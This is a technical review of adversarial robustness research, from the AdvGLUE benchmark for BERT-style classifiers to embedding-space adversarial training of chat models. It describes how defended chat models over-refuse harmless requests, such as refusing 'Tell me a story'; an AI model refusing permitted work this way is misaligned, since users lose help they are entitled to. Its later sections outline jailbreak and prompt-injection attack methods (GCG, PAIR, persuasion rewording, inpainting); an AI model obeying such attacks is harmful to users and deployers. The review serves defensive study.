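AdvGLUE is a collection of altered GLUE examples used to test every model on the same texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it because the papers on FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT had each measured robustness differently. On its hidden test set, FreeLB left RoBERTa's average score almost unchanged, SMART raised it by 3.5 points and InfoBERT lowered it by 4.2. The team had no obvious reason to be hard on these methods, since it included FreeLB and SMART co-authors and five of InfoBERT's seven authors, among them Boxin Wang, who led both InfoBERT and AdvGLUE.

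### Fourteen attacks and four filters

The source texts come from GLUE's public development sets for five tasks: SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Wang and colleagues applied 14 attacks of three kinds:

- **Five change words.** They are TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, PSO and the team's own CompAttack, which mixes typos with several kinds of substitute.
- **Five change sentences.** Three rewrite the syntax. Two add a distraction, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true".
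- **Four use examples that people wrote**, directly or through templates. They draw on ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD, StressTest (reasoning about numbers) and CheckList, which includes reviews that praise a film and add that the writer used to dislike it.

The word and syntax attacks need a model to search against. Wang and colleagues used three such surrogates, all fine-tuned on GLUE: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. They then filtered the results:

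1. Discard any text that does not also fool the other two surrogates.
2. Discard word-level edits that change more than 15% of the words. For syntax attacks, keep the rewrites closest in meaning to the original.
3. Show each remaining text to five trained annotators, and discard it unless at least four agree on a label.
4. Discard it if their label differs from the original one.

The distractions and human-written examples skipped these filters because Wang and colleagues already considered them valid. They make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, so about a third of AdvGLUE did not have to fool the surrogate models.

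### Why nine in ten texts were discarded

The filters removed about 90% of the generated texts. The paper's own breakdown differs from the explanation in its abstract, according to which these texts had changed the meaning or misled the annotators. These figures are averages over the five tasks for word-level attacks, calculated from the paper's rates for each task.

| Outcome | Share of generated texts |
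|---|---|
| Did not fool the other surrogates | 54.6% |
| Changed too many words | 25.9% |
| Annotators disagreed | 7.7% |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 4.6% |
| Kept | 7.2% |

Most of the discarded texts were removed before human review. Annotators reviewed a fifth of the texts and rejected 63% of those. That rejection rate still casts doubt on experiments that rely on automatic checks alone, including Li and colleagues' comparison of defences.

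Annotators accepted misspellings much more often than synonyms. On film reviews, they accepted 78% of the TextBugger edits they saw and 37% of the TextFooler edits. In Jin and colleagues' earlier study, judges gave TextFooler's altered reviews the original label 92% of the time. The two studies used different rules for judging edits, but the transfer filter probably matters too, because an edit that changes the answers of three separate models may have changed the opinion in the review.

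Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished set. They measured this by comparing one annotator's answer with the majority answer of five annotators, including that one. At least four of the five had agreed, so the accuracy could hardly have been much below 80%.

### Average scores

All the models in the table are the large versions, and DeBERTa had ordinary fine-tuning.

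| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Change on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | +0.26 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | +3.50 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | −4.17 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | −3.39 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | |

The paper's text gives SMART's gain as 3.71 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.50. The paper also calls FreeLB "particularly helpful" for RoBERTa's robustness, which overstates a gain of a quarter of a point. Switching from RoBERTa to DeBERTa added 10.7 points, three times as much as SMART did. The paper has no results for ALUM or for methods with larger perturbations, such as FreeLB++, so it doesn't test whether perturbations work when they are large enough.

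### SMART's gain comes from the smallest task

The overall average weights each task equally, although MNLI has six times as many test items as RTE. Both the overall average and the next table use the mean of MNLI's two parts as the MNLI score and the mean of accuracy and F1 as the QQP score.

| Task | Test items | RoBERTa | FreeLB | SMART | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1,864 | 45.2 | 29.6 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
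| SST-2 | 1,420 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| QNLI | 968 | 52.5 | 62.3 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| QQP | 422 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 54.3 | 42.4 |
| RTE | 304 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 70.4 | 39.5 |

The ranking of the methods depends on how the scores are averaged. SMART scored 25 points higher than RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning on RTE and about 5 points higher on QQP, but it scored lower on the three largest tasks. Without RTE, ordinary RoBERTa averages 51.4 and SMART 49.5. If every test item counts equally, ordinary RoBERTa answers 51% correctly, SMART 50%, and FreeLB and InfoBERT 48% each, assuming the two parts of MNLI are about the same size.

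The gain on RTE is too large to be due to chance in which 304 items the test includes, but part of it may be a selection effect. Many of the items were chosen because they fooled another RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same data, which is why ordinary RoBERTa scores 45.4%, below the 50% that guessing would give. InfoBERT's RTE result is unreliable because its training run probably went wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary RTE was only 74.0%, compared with 86.6% for RoBERTa.

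The test labels are also unevenly distributed. Always guessing each task's most common label would give an average accuracy of 57.1%, leaving out F1. By the same measure, RoBERTa scores 51.7%, FreeLB 51.6%, SMART 55.7% and InfoBERT 47.4%. A training method could move these scores by several points merely by making a model favour one label.

### Scores by type of attack

Wang and colleagues also report accuracy for each type of attack, averaged over tasks. The first row is the mean of their scores for the five word-level categories.

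| Attack | Test items | RoBERTa | FreeLB | SMART | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 2,546 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 55.4 |
| Syntax | 672 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 55.3 | 44.6 |
| Distraction | 1,013 | 41.9 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 31.5 |
| CheckList | 303 | 37.8 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 34.3 |
| StressTest | 194 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 28.4 | 42.3 |
| ANLI | 193 | 16.6 | 29.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 57 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 31.6 | 43.9 |

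On AdvGLUE, FreeLB did worse than ordinary RoBERTa on four of the five word-level attacks, where its benefit should be clearest if training against shifted embeddings protects a model by covering an attacker's edits. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that FreeLB clearly helped BERT withstand direct attacks on news articles and long film reviews. AdvGLUE's texts are shorter, mostly single sentences or pairs, and FreeLB++ also helped much less on short reviews when Formento and colleagues tested it.

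SMART's six-point gain on word-level attacks, which appears to be the best result for embedding perturbation in the table, may come mostly from RTE. That task supplies only 168 of the 2,546 word-level items but makes up a fifth of each average. If SMART's 25-point gain on RTE was similar for every attack, it accounts for five of the six points. With BERT, SMART lowered the word-level average from 39.8 to 39.0.

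FreeLB's large gains are on human-written examples. It answered 56 of the 193 ANLI items correctly, compared with 32 for ordinary RoBERTa. On Adversarial SQuAD, it answered 37 of the 57 items correctly, compared with RoBERTa's 20. It did better on both sets than every other model Wang and colleagues tested, including DeBERTa. Better generalisation, rather than robustness inside the perturbation ball, probably explains these gains, as well as FreeLB's earlier improvement on reading passages containing misleading sentences.

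The Adversarial SQuAD result is weaker evidence than it looks because all 57 items have the same correct label, "not answered". A model that gave this answer more often would score higher even if its comprehension had not improved. The CheckList gain of 29 points, over 303 items and three tasks, is stronger evidence.

### One training run and a fixed set of texts

Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. Their tuning favoured the defences, because they fine-tuned ordinary RoBERTa with one group of settings but searched over settings for SMART and FreeLB. For InfoBERT, they tried several settings and reported the best scores on ordinary GLUE and on the AdvGLUE test set itself, but it still scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

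Because the texts are fixed, a model can score well just by making different mistakes from the surrogate models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that ELECTRA, a model from a different family, averaged only 41.7. They take this to mean that the texts expose weaknesses that different models share.

ELECTRA's scores only weakly support that conclusion. It equalled or beat RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. Its average is low because it scored 23.0% on RTE and 14.6% and 20.2% on the two parts of MNLI, all far below chance. Reversing every RTE answer would have given it 77%, close to DeBERTa's 79%. It would be odd for ELECTRA to share the surrogates' mistakes more closely than another RoBERTa does, so someone may have mixed up its labels.

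### Repeated runs and CreAT

In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) partly addressed the lack of repeated runs by fine-tuning BERT-base five times with each method. They tested the resulting models on AdvGLUE's public development set, which holds about a tenth of the data.

| Training | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | MNLI (two parts) | RTE | Average |
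|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 50.8 | 40.1 | 32.6 / 19.3 | 37.0 | 35.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 51.0 | 45.4 | 33.5 / 21.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| Longer ordinary pre-training | 32.0 | 48.5 | 43.4 | 27.6 / 20.8 | 45.9 | 36.4 |
| CreAT pre-training | 35.3 | 51.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 / 22.0 | 45.2 | 39.1 |

FreeLB's 2.2-point gain is the most reliable AdvGLUE result for embedding-space fine-tuning, because it averages over several runs. Most of the gain comes from QNLI and RTE, where FreeLB also helped RoBERTa. The improvement is small, and the model still gets more than 60% of the items wrong.

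CreAT is Wu and colleagues' own method. They had noticed that ordinary embedding perturbations can fool the classification layer while barely changing the encoder's output, the vectors that represent each token in its context. On HellaSwag, adversarial perturbations moved that output no further than random noise did, and training on them lowered BERT-base's accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%. CreAT still perturbs the input embeddings, but it looks for a perturbation that also moves the encoder's output:

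$$\delta^*=\underset{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)-\tau\cos\big(h_\theta(X),\,h_\theta(X+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here h is the encoder's output, and cos is the cosine similarity between this output before and after the perturbation. The weight τ controls how much that similarity counts, and setting τ to zero gives ordinary PGD. The model then trains with equal weight on the losses at the original and perturbed embeddings.

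Wu and colleagues continued DeBERTa-large's pre-training with CreAT for 100,000 steps and then fine-tuned it normally. Its average on the hidden test set rose from 59.1 to 61.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in March 2022. They averaged seven scores, so their figure for DeBERTa is lower than the 60.86 above. With AdvGLUE's own averaging, the gain is about 1.6 points. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on SST-2 and 7.1 on QQP, but fell by 6.9 on RTE and slightly on MNLI.

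This result provides little evidence about fine-tuning, since all the perturbation took place in pre-training. Wu and colleagues also didn't report results for a DeBERTa with the same amount of additional ordinary pre-training. They did for BERT-base, where the additional pre-training accounted for 1.0 of CreAT's 3.7-point gain.

### Chat models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually test chat models on the public development set, so comparisons with the test scores above are only approximate. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used 121 items from MNLI, 148 from QNLI, 78 from QQP and 81 from RTE. Together with the 148 development items from SST-2, these add up to the 576 items that Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used to test more recent models in *aiXamine*.

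Deniz and colleagues also used AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE with 38,054 items. *DecodingTrust* (2023) introduced it, with texts generated to fool Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open chat models. The texts generated to fool Alpaca also fooled GPT-4 in 37% of attempts on one part of MNLI and 73% on QQP.

The averages below are calculated from Deniz and colleagues' scores for each task.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
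|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 77.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.5 | 57.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 |

These models presumably had no embedding-space adversarial training, and all of them scored well above the RoBERTa models that did. Several are small or fast versions of their families, and stronger models have since appeared, so current models would probably score higher than the table shows. Better models have raised AdvGLUE scores far more than FreeLB or SMART did. But the much smaller DeBERTa-v3-large also reached 80.1% on the development set with GenerAT, which trains on real replacement words.

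High AdvGLUE scores don't prove that chat models resist attacks. The texts were selected to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and they have been public since 2021, so some may have ended up in training data. Deniz and colleagues also don't report scores on the unaltered sentences, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate. A chat model may get an MNLI item wrong because of the edit, or because it applies a different standard of entailment than GLUE's annotators did.

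The lower scores on AdvGLUE++ are ambiguous too. The 20 models that Deniz and colleagues list in detail all scored between 42% and 58% on its RTE items, close to guessing, compared with 78% to 96% on AdvGLUE's RTE items. The newer attacks may be stronger, but many of the edits may also have changed the correct answer. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected most of the word-level edits they saw.

One of the paper's main findings shows why scores on ordinary text matter. Llama 3.1 8B had a combined score of 56.9 on the two benchmarks, while a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in robustness, saying that training makes the model overconfident and sensitive to small changes. But random guessing would score about 47, so a model that scores 2.6 is probably failing to give answers in the expected form, perhaps because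 its long reasoning reaches the 2,048-token limit.

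## Whether the approach protects chat models from adversarial prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it should refuse. Since 2024, several teams have trained chat models on perturbed embeddings to resist jailbreaks, and this has worked against many kinds of attack. But the trained models often refuse harmless requests too, and naturally worded jailbreaks still work on them.

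### What changes when the model writes text

An attacker has more freedom against a chat model than in the earlier experiments. An edit to a film review had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, but a jailbreak can take any form as long as it gets the model to give a harmful answer. Some attacks, such as GCG, add a string of tokens that need not make sense. Others, such as PAIR, use a second language model to reword the whole request. In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads.

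Adversarial prompts that add tokens to a request, and most that rewrite it, fall outside any perturbation ball around the original, so protection against them depends on how the model behaves outside that ball.

A chat model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing too much, and one that refuses everything has a jailbreak success rate of zero. Sentiment classifiers don't have this problem, because giving every review the same label would make them inaccurate. Attack results for chat models therefore mean little without the share of harmless requests that the model still answers.

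### Training against perturbed requests

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced two methods. The first, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid X+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(y_h\mid X+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid X_u)$$

X is the grid of embeddings for a harmful request, y_h is a harmful answer to it, and y_s is the safe answer, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third term trains the model on an ordinary request X_u with a good answer y_u, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

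Ten gradient steps approximate the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The perturbation to each token is limited to 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. By comparison, even a word's nearest neighbours in BERT's embedding table are typically 80% to 95% of an embedding's length away.

The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model with its original version p₀ and minimises

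$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_s\mid X+\delta)}{p_0(y_s\mid X)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_h\mid X+\delta)}{p_0(y_h\mid X)}$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should then be e², or about 7.4, times what it was in the original model. Because the target is finite, pushing the model past it would not lower the loss.

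The main attraction of embedding-space training is that it takes less computation. R2D2, an earlier method, searches for harmful token strings during training, and each string takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. CAT and CAPO need ten of each. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses about 299 times as many passes as CAPO. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, at $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT.

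### Gains against text attacks

Fu and Wang (2026) ran the broadest test of CAT in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They tested six models against six attacks, using 100 harmful requests and a radius of 0.05. Four of the attacks add tokens and two reword the request. ER-CAT is their own variant of CAT.

The table shows the success rate averaged over the six attacks and how often, on ordinary requests, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an old OpenAI model. All figures are percentages.

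| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

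CAT lowered the attacks' success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, a much more consistent benefit than FreeLB or SMART gave classifiers. But the models' win rates fell by 14 to 75 points, and Mistral became nearly useless by this measure.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gain in robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO without the perturbations, the model became no more robust. This result doesn't rule out that random noise would also have helped.

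They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the first can stand in for the second. The evidence is weak, because a correlation of 0.99 with their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

Rewording attacks give less consistent results. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against Zephyr trained with R2D2 and 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT. When Dékány and colleagues attacked the released models, PAIR succeeded 7.5% of the time against the R2D2 model and 42.5% against the CAT model. Both teams used only 40 requests, and PAIR's strength probably depends on which language model does the rewording.

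Some of the apparent robustness is also a reaction to how requests are phrased. The harmful training requests are mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse commands, even harmless ones, but accept the same requests when phrased politely. For example, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story". Standard multiple-choice tests miss this problem because testers usually run them without chat formatting.

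### A theory for linear transformers

Fu and Wang also tried to prove why training on shifted embeddings should protect a model against added tokens. They studied a much simpler problem, in which the prompt contains N worked examples of a linear regression task and the model predicts the answer for a new input. During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, an attacker changes the raw inputs of the last M examples, each by up to ρ, to represent a string of added tokens.

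They proved that the expected error under this attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. A larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The model has a single layer of linear attention, without the nonlinear steps of a real transformer.
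- Inputs and task weights follow normal distributions, and the labels contain no noise.
- Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself, and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.
- The attention weights start from a special symmetric arrangement, with many entries set to zero.
- Embeddings have no more dimensions than the raw inputs. This fits chat models if each token counts as one input dimension, since their vocabularies are larger than their embeddings.

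The theorem links the two kinds of robustness in a case that can be solved mathematically, but it explains little about CAT in practice. At the radius of 0.05 that Fu and Wang used, ε⁴ is 0.00000625, which barely changes the bound unless the smallest singular value is about as small as the radius.

A model could also cancel the effect by enlarging its embeddings. Multiplying the embedding matrix by 10 multiplies every σ⁴ by 10,000 but leaves ε⁴ unchanged. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent this.

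The formula for the trained model also implies that if the embedding matrix stays fixed while ε grows, every prediction shrinks towards zero. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack but useless, like a chat model that refuses every request.

The bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small, so ER-CAT penalizes the variance of the singular values. The results were mixed. ER-CAT was more robust than CAT on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, with a slightly lower win rate, and on Vicuna it preserved far more usefulness than CAT did. On Gemma, it was slightly worse on both measures. On Llama 3.1, it was about as robust as CAT, but its win rate was 16 points lower.

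Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial loss at 0.5 for CAT and only 0.1 for ER-CAT. That difference could explain the better answers from Vicuna and Mistral without any effect from the penalty. Changing the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect.

### Mixing in reworded requests

CAT trains only on small shifts around the embeddings of the original request, and a reworded request may be far from them. Dékány and colleagues therefore designed MixAT to train around reworded requests too. In half of the training batches, MixAT rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, a technique called PAP, and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request, as CAT does.

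The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven methods, including simply asking, succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 from XSTest, a set designed to provoke needless refusals.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
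| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT, retrained | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Reworded text only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, separately | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG text | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

The model trained only on text resisted rewording but not added tokens, while CAT, which trains on embeddings, resisted added tokens but not rewording. Most of the improvement in the "any attack" column comes from using both kinds of training. Perturbing the reworded text, instead of alternating between the two, protected the model on only three more of the 40 requests. With so few requests, MixAT's 15% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 30%.

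The attacks must be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of them in advance against the original model, the "any attack" rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (Their text gives 12.5% for Zephyr, but their table gives 15%, a difference of one request.) Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, less than with CAT, because MixAT trained for fewer steps.

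Over-refusal was worse on the other models. MixAT cut the "any attack" rate from 90% to 25% on Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 7.5% on Qwen2.5 32B, but the trained models answered only 40% and 47% of the harmless requests, compared with 98% or more before training. After training on reworded text alone, they answered 84% and 92%. Some of the robustness that embedding perturbation added may therefore come from the models refusing more requests in general.

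### Natural prompts that still get through

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argued in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (February 2026) that this kind of training searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but that a few hundred prompts poorly represent the ways people can ask for something harmful. Earlier studies had got past models' refusals just by putting a request in the past tense or translating it.

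Their remedy, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt when given the answer, to propose many natural-sounding prompts for each harmful answer. DAT keeps the 1,600 prompts that work best on the undefended model and applies CAT to them. The same generator also serves as an attack called inpainting. Best-of-N, another attack, tries many random alterations of one prompt. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests.

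| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG text | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

CAT and MixAT held up well against every attack tested except inpainting, which succeeded on most requests. In earlier tests by Dékány and colleagues, which did not include inpainting, MixAT with GCG text failed on only 15% of requests with the same base model.

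The last two rows isolate the effect of embedding perturbation, because both models trained on the same kind of generated prompts. Perturbation cut Best-of-N's success rate from 88% to zero and GCG's from 20% to 8%, while XSTest compliance fell by seven points. This is probably the best evidence that embedding perturbation protects chat models, since it blocked many more attacks with few extra refusals. But it made the model somewhat more vulnerable to inpainting. Perturbation seems to help most against attacks that make small or strange changes to a known request, and least against those that phrase the request in a new way.

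Hu and colleagues set no radius and limited the perturbation only through the number of steps. They did the same for CAT, so a small radius can't explain CAT's failure against inpainting.

DAT's result against inpainting overstates its robustness, because it was trained on prompts from the same method that was later used to attack it. The result also depended heavily on the quality of those prompts. With similar compliance, the model resisted inpainting 78% of the time when trained on the best 16 prompts for each harmful behaviour, compared with 39% for the worst 16.

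### Giving more weight to difficult requests

Ordinary CAT averages the loss over all harmful requests, so a few that still succeed can disappear in the average. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, published in May, leave the perturbations alone and change the average. Their method, WARDEN, minimises

$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

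Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on request i. The constant r limits how far the requests' weights may depart from equality, measured by KL divergence, and κ keeps the calculation stable. A smaller λ concentrates training more on the requests with the highest losses. For example, two requests with losses of 1 and 3 get 45% and 55% of the weight if λ + κ is 10, but 12% and 88% if it is 1.

WARDEN works best when it recalculates λ for every batch. On Mistral 7B, this lowered the average attack success rate from CAPO's 44.1% to 20.6%, with little change in usefulness. On Zephyr, it lowered the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 47.5% of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%. No attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B trained with a version of CAT, but the model answered 65% of the harmless requests, down from 100%.

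Many of the other gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded an average of 1.25% of the time against the publicly released CAT model, 6.25% against Zhang and colleagues' retrained copy, and 5% against the undefended model. Their attacks on the undefended model were also weak, since GCG succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 47.5% in Dékány and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues used four types of attack on 40 requests and left out PAIR and inpainting, against which CAT does worst. They acknowledge that giving more weight to difficult examples in the training data doesn't prepare a model for very different attacks.

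### A negative result on prompt injection

Chen, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *SecPO* that embedding perturbation did not help against prompt injection. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on documents containing hidden instructions, using DPO, a loss that rewards the model for preferring the answer to the user's request over the answer to the attacker's.

For the embedding version, they added ten trainable vectors to the hidden instructions, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". Before each model update, they adjusted these vectors with five or ten gradient steps to make the model obey the attacker. They tried each number of steps with the vectors in three different positions, for a total of six configurations.

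The table shows how often at least one of six fixed attack templates succeeded on 9,160 test examples, along with two measures of usefulness. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, and AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of another model.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 46.5 | 23.7 |
| Fixed text attacks | 1.8 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
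| Vectors scattered, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 | 18.3 |
| Vectors scattered, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 | 17.2 |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 | 18.4 |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 | 16.9 |
| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 | 19.6 |
| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 | 17.0 |
| Text attacks found by search | 2.3 | 46.2 | 19.4 |

All six configurations did worse than training on fixed text attacks. More steps made the model more robust but also less capable. Chen and colleagues abandoned the approach and searched for harmful text instead.

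### Why the results disagree

The studies differ most in their baselines. Xhonneux and colleagues compared CAT mainly with undefended models. By that standard, Chen and colleagues' results would count as a success, since the attack success rate fell from 98.1% to 7.0% or less. But training on fixed text attacks lowered it to 1.8%, which left almost no room for improvement. The two best embedding configurations were only 0.4 percentage points worse than that, a difference that another training run might reverse.

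The test also favoured the baseline, which had trained on fixed templates much like those in the test. The baseline failed 85% to 95% of the time against attacks that search for new wording. Chen and colleagues did not report how the embedding-trained models performed against them.

Their own later results suggest that this omission matters. A model trained with the same DPO loss on text found by search scored 2.3% on the fixed templates, also slightly worse than the baseline. Yet this training cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 29.2%. The fixed templates alone would therefore have counted against this method, as they did against embedding perturbation.

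The tasks and perturbations differ as well:

| | Xhonneux and colleagues | Fu and Wang | Hu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Desired behaviour** | Refuse the request | Refuse the request | Refuse the request | Do the user's task and ignore the attacker |
| **What moves** | Every token of the request | Every token of the request | Every token of the request | Ten added vectors |
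| **Limit for each token** | 5–10% of average embedding length | 0.05 | No radius, only a number of steps | No radius, 5 or 10 steps |
| **Strongest test** | GCG and rewording | GCG and rewording | Generated natural prompts | Fixed templates |

A model that becomes more inclined to refuse will look better on the first three tasks. General caution is less useful against prompt injection, where the model has to carry out the user's request while ignoring the right words in the document. Chen and colleagues' vectors also started as a few common words that carry no instruction, whereas CAT perturbs the harmful request itself. The sizes of the two perturbations are hard to compare. Each Llama 3.1 8B embedding has 4,096 numbers, so with Chen and colleagues' optimiser and learning rate, ten steps can move a vector by roughly 0.3 at most, but they did not express this as a share of the embeddings'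 length.

The loss may also have limited their models' robustness. DPO keeps a model close to its original version, which obeys injected instructions. When Chen and colleagues instead compared the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the clean document, the success rates of adaptive attacks fell by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. CAPO similarly compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the unperturbed prompt. Nobody has yet combined Chen and colleagues' improved loss with embedding perturbation and tested the result against the adaptive attacks.
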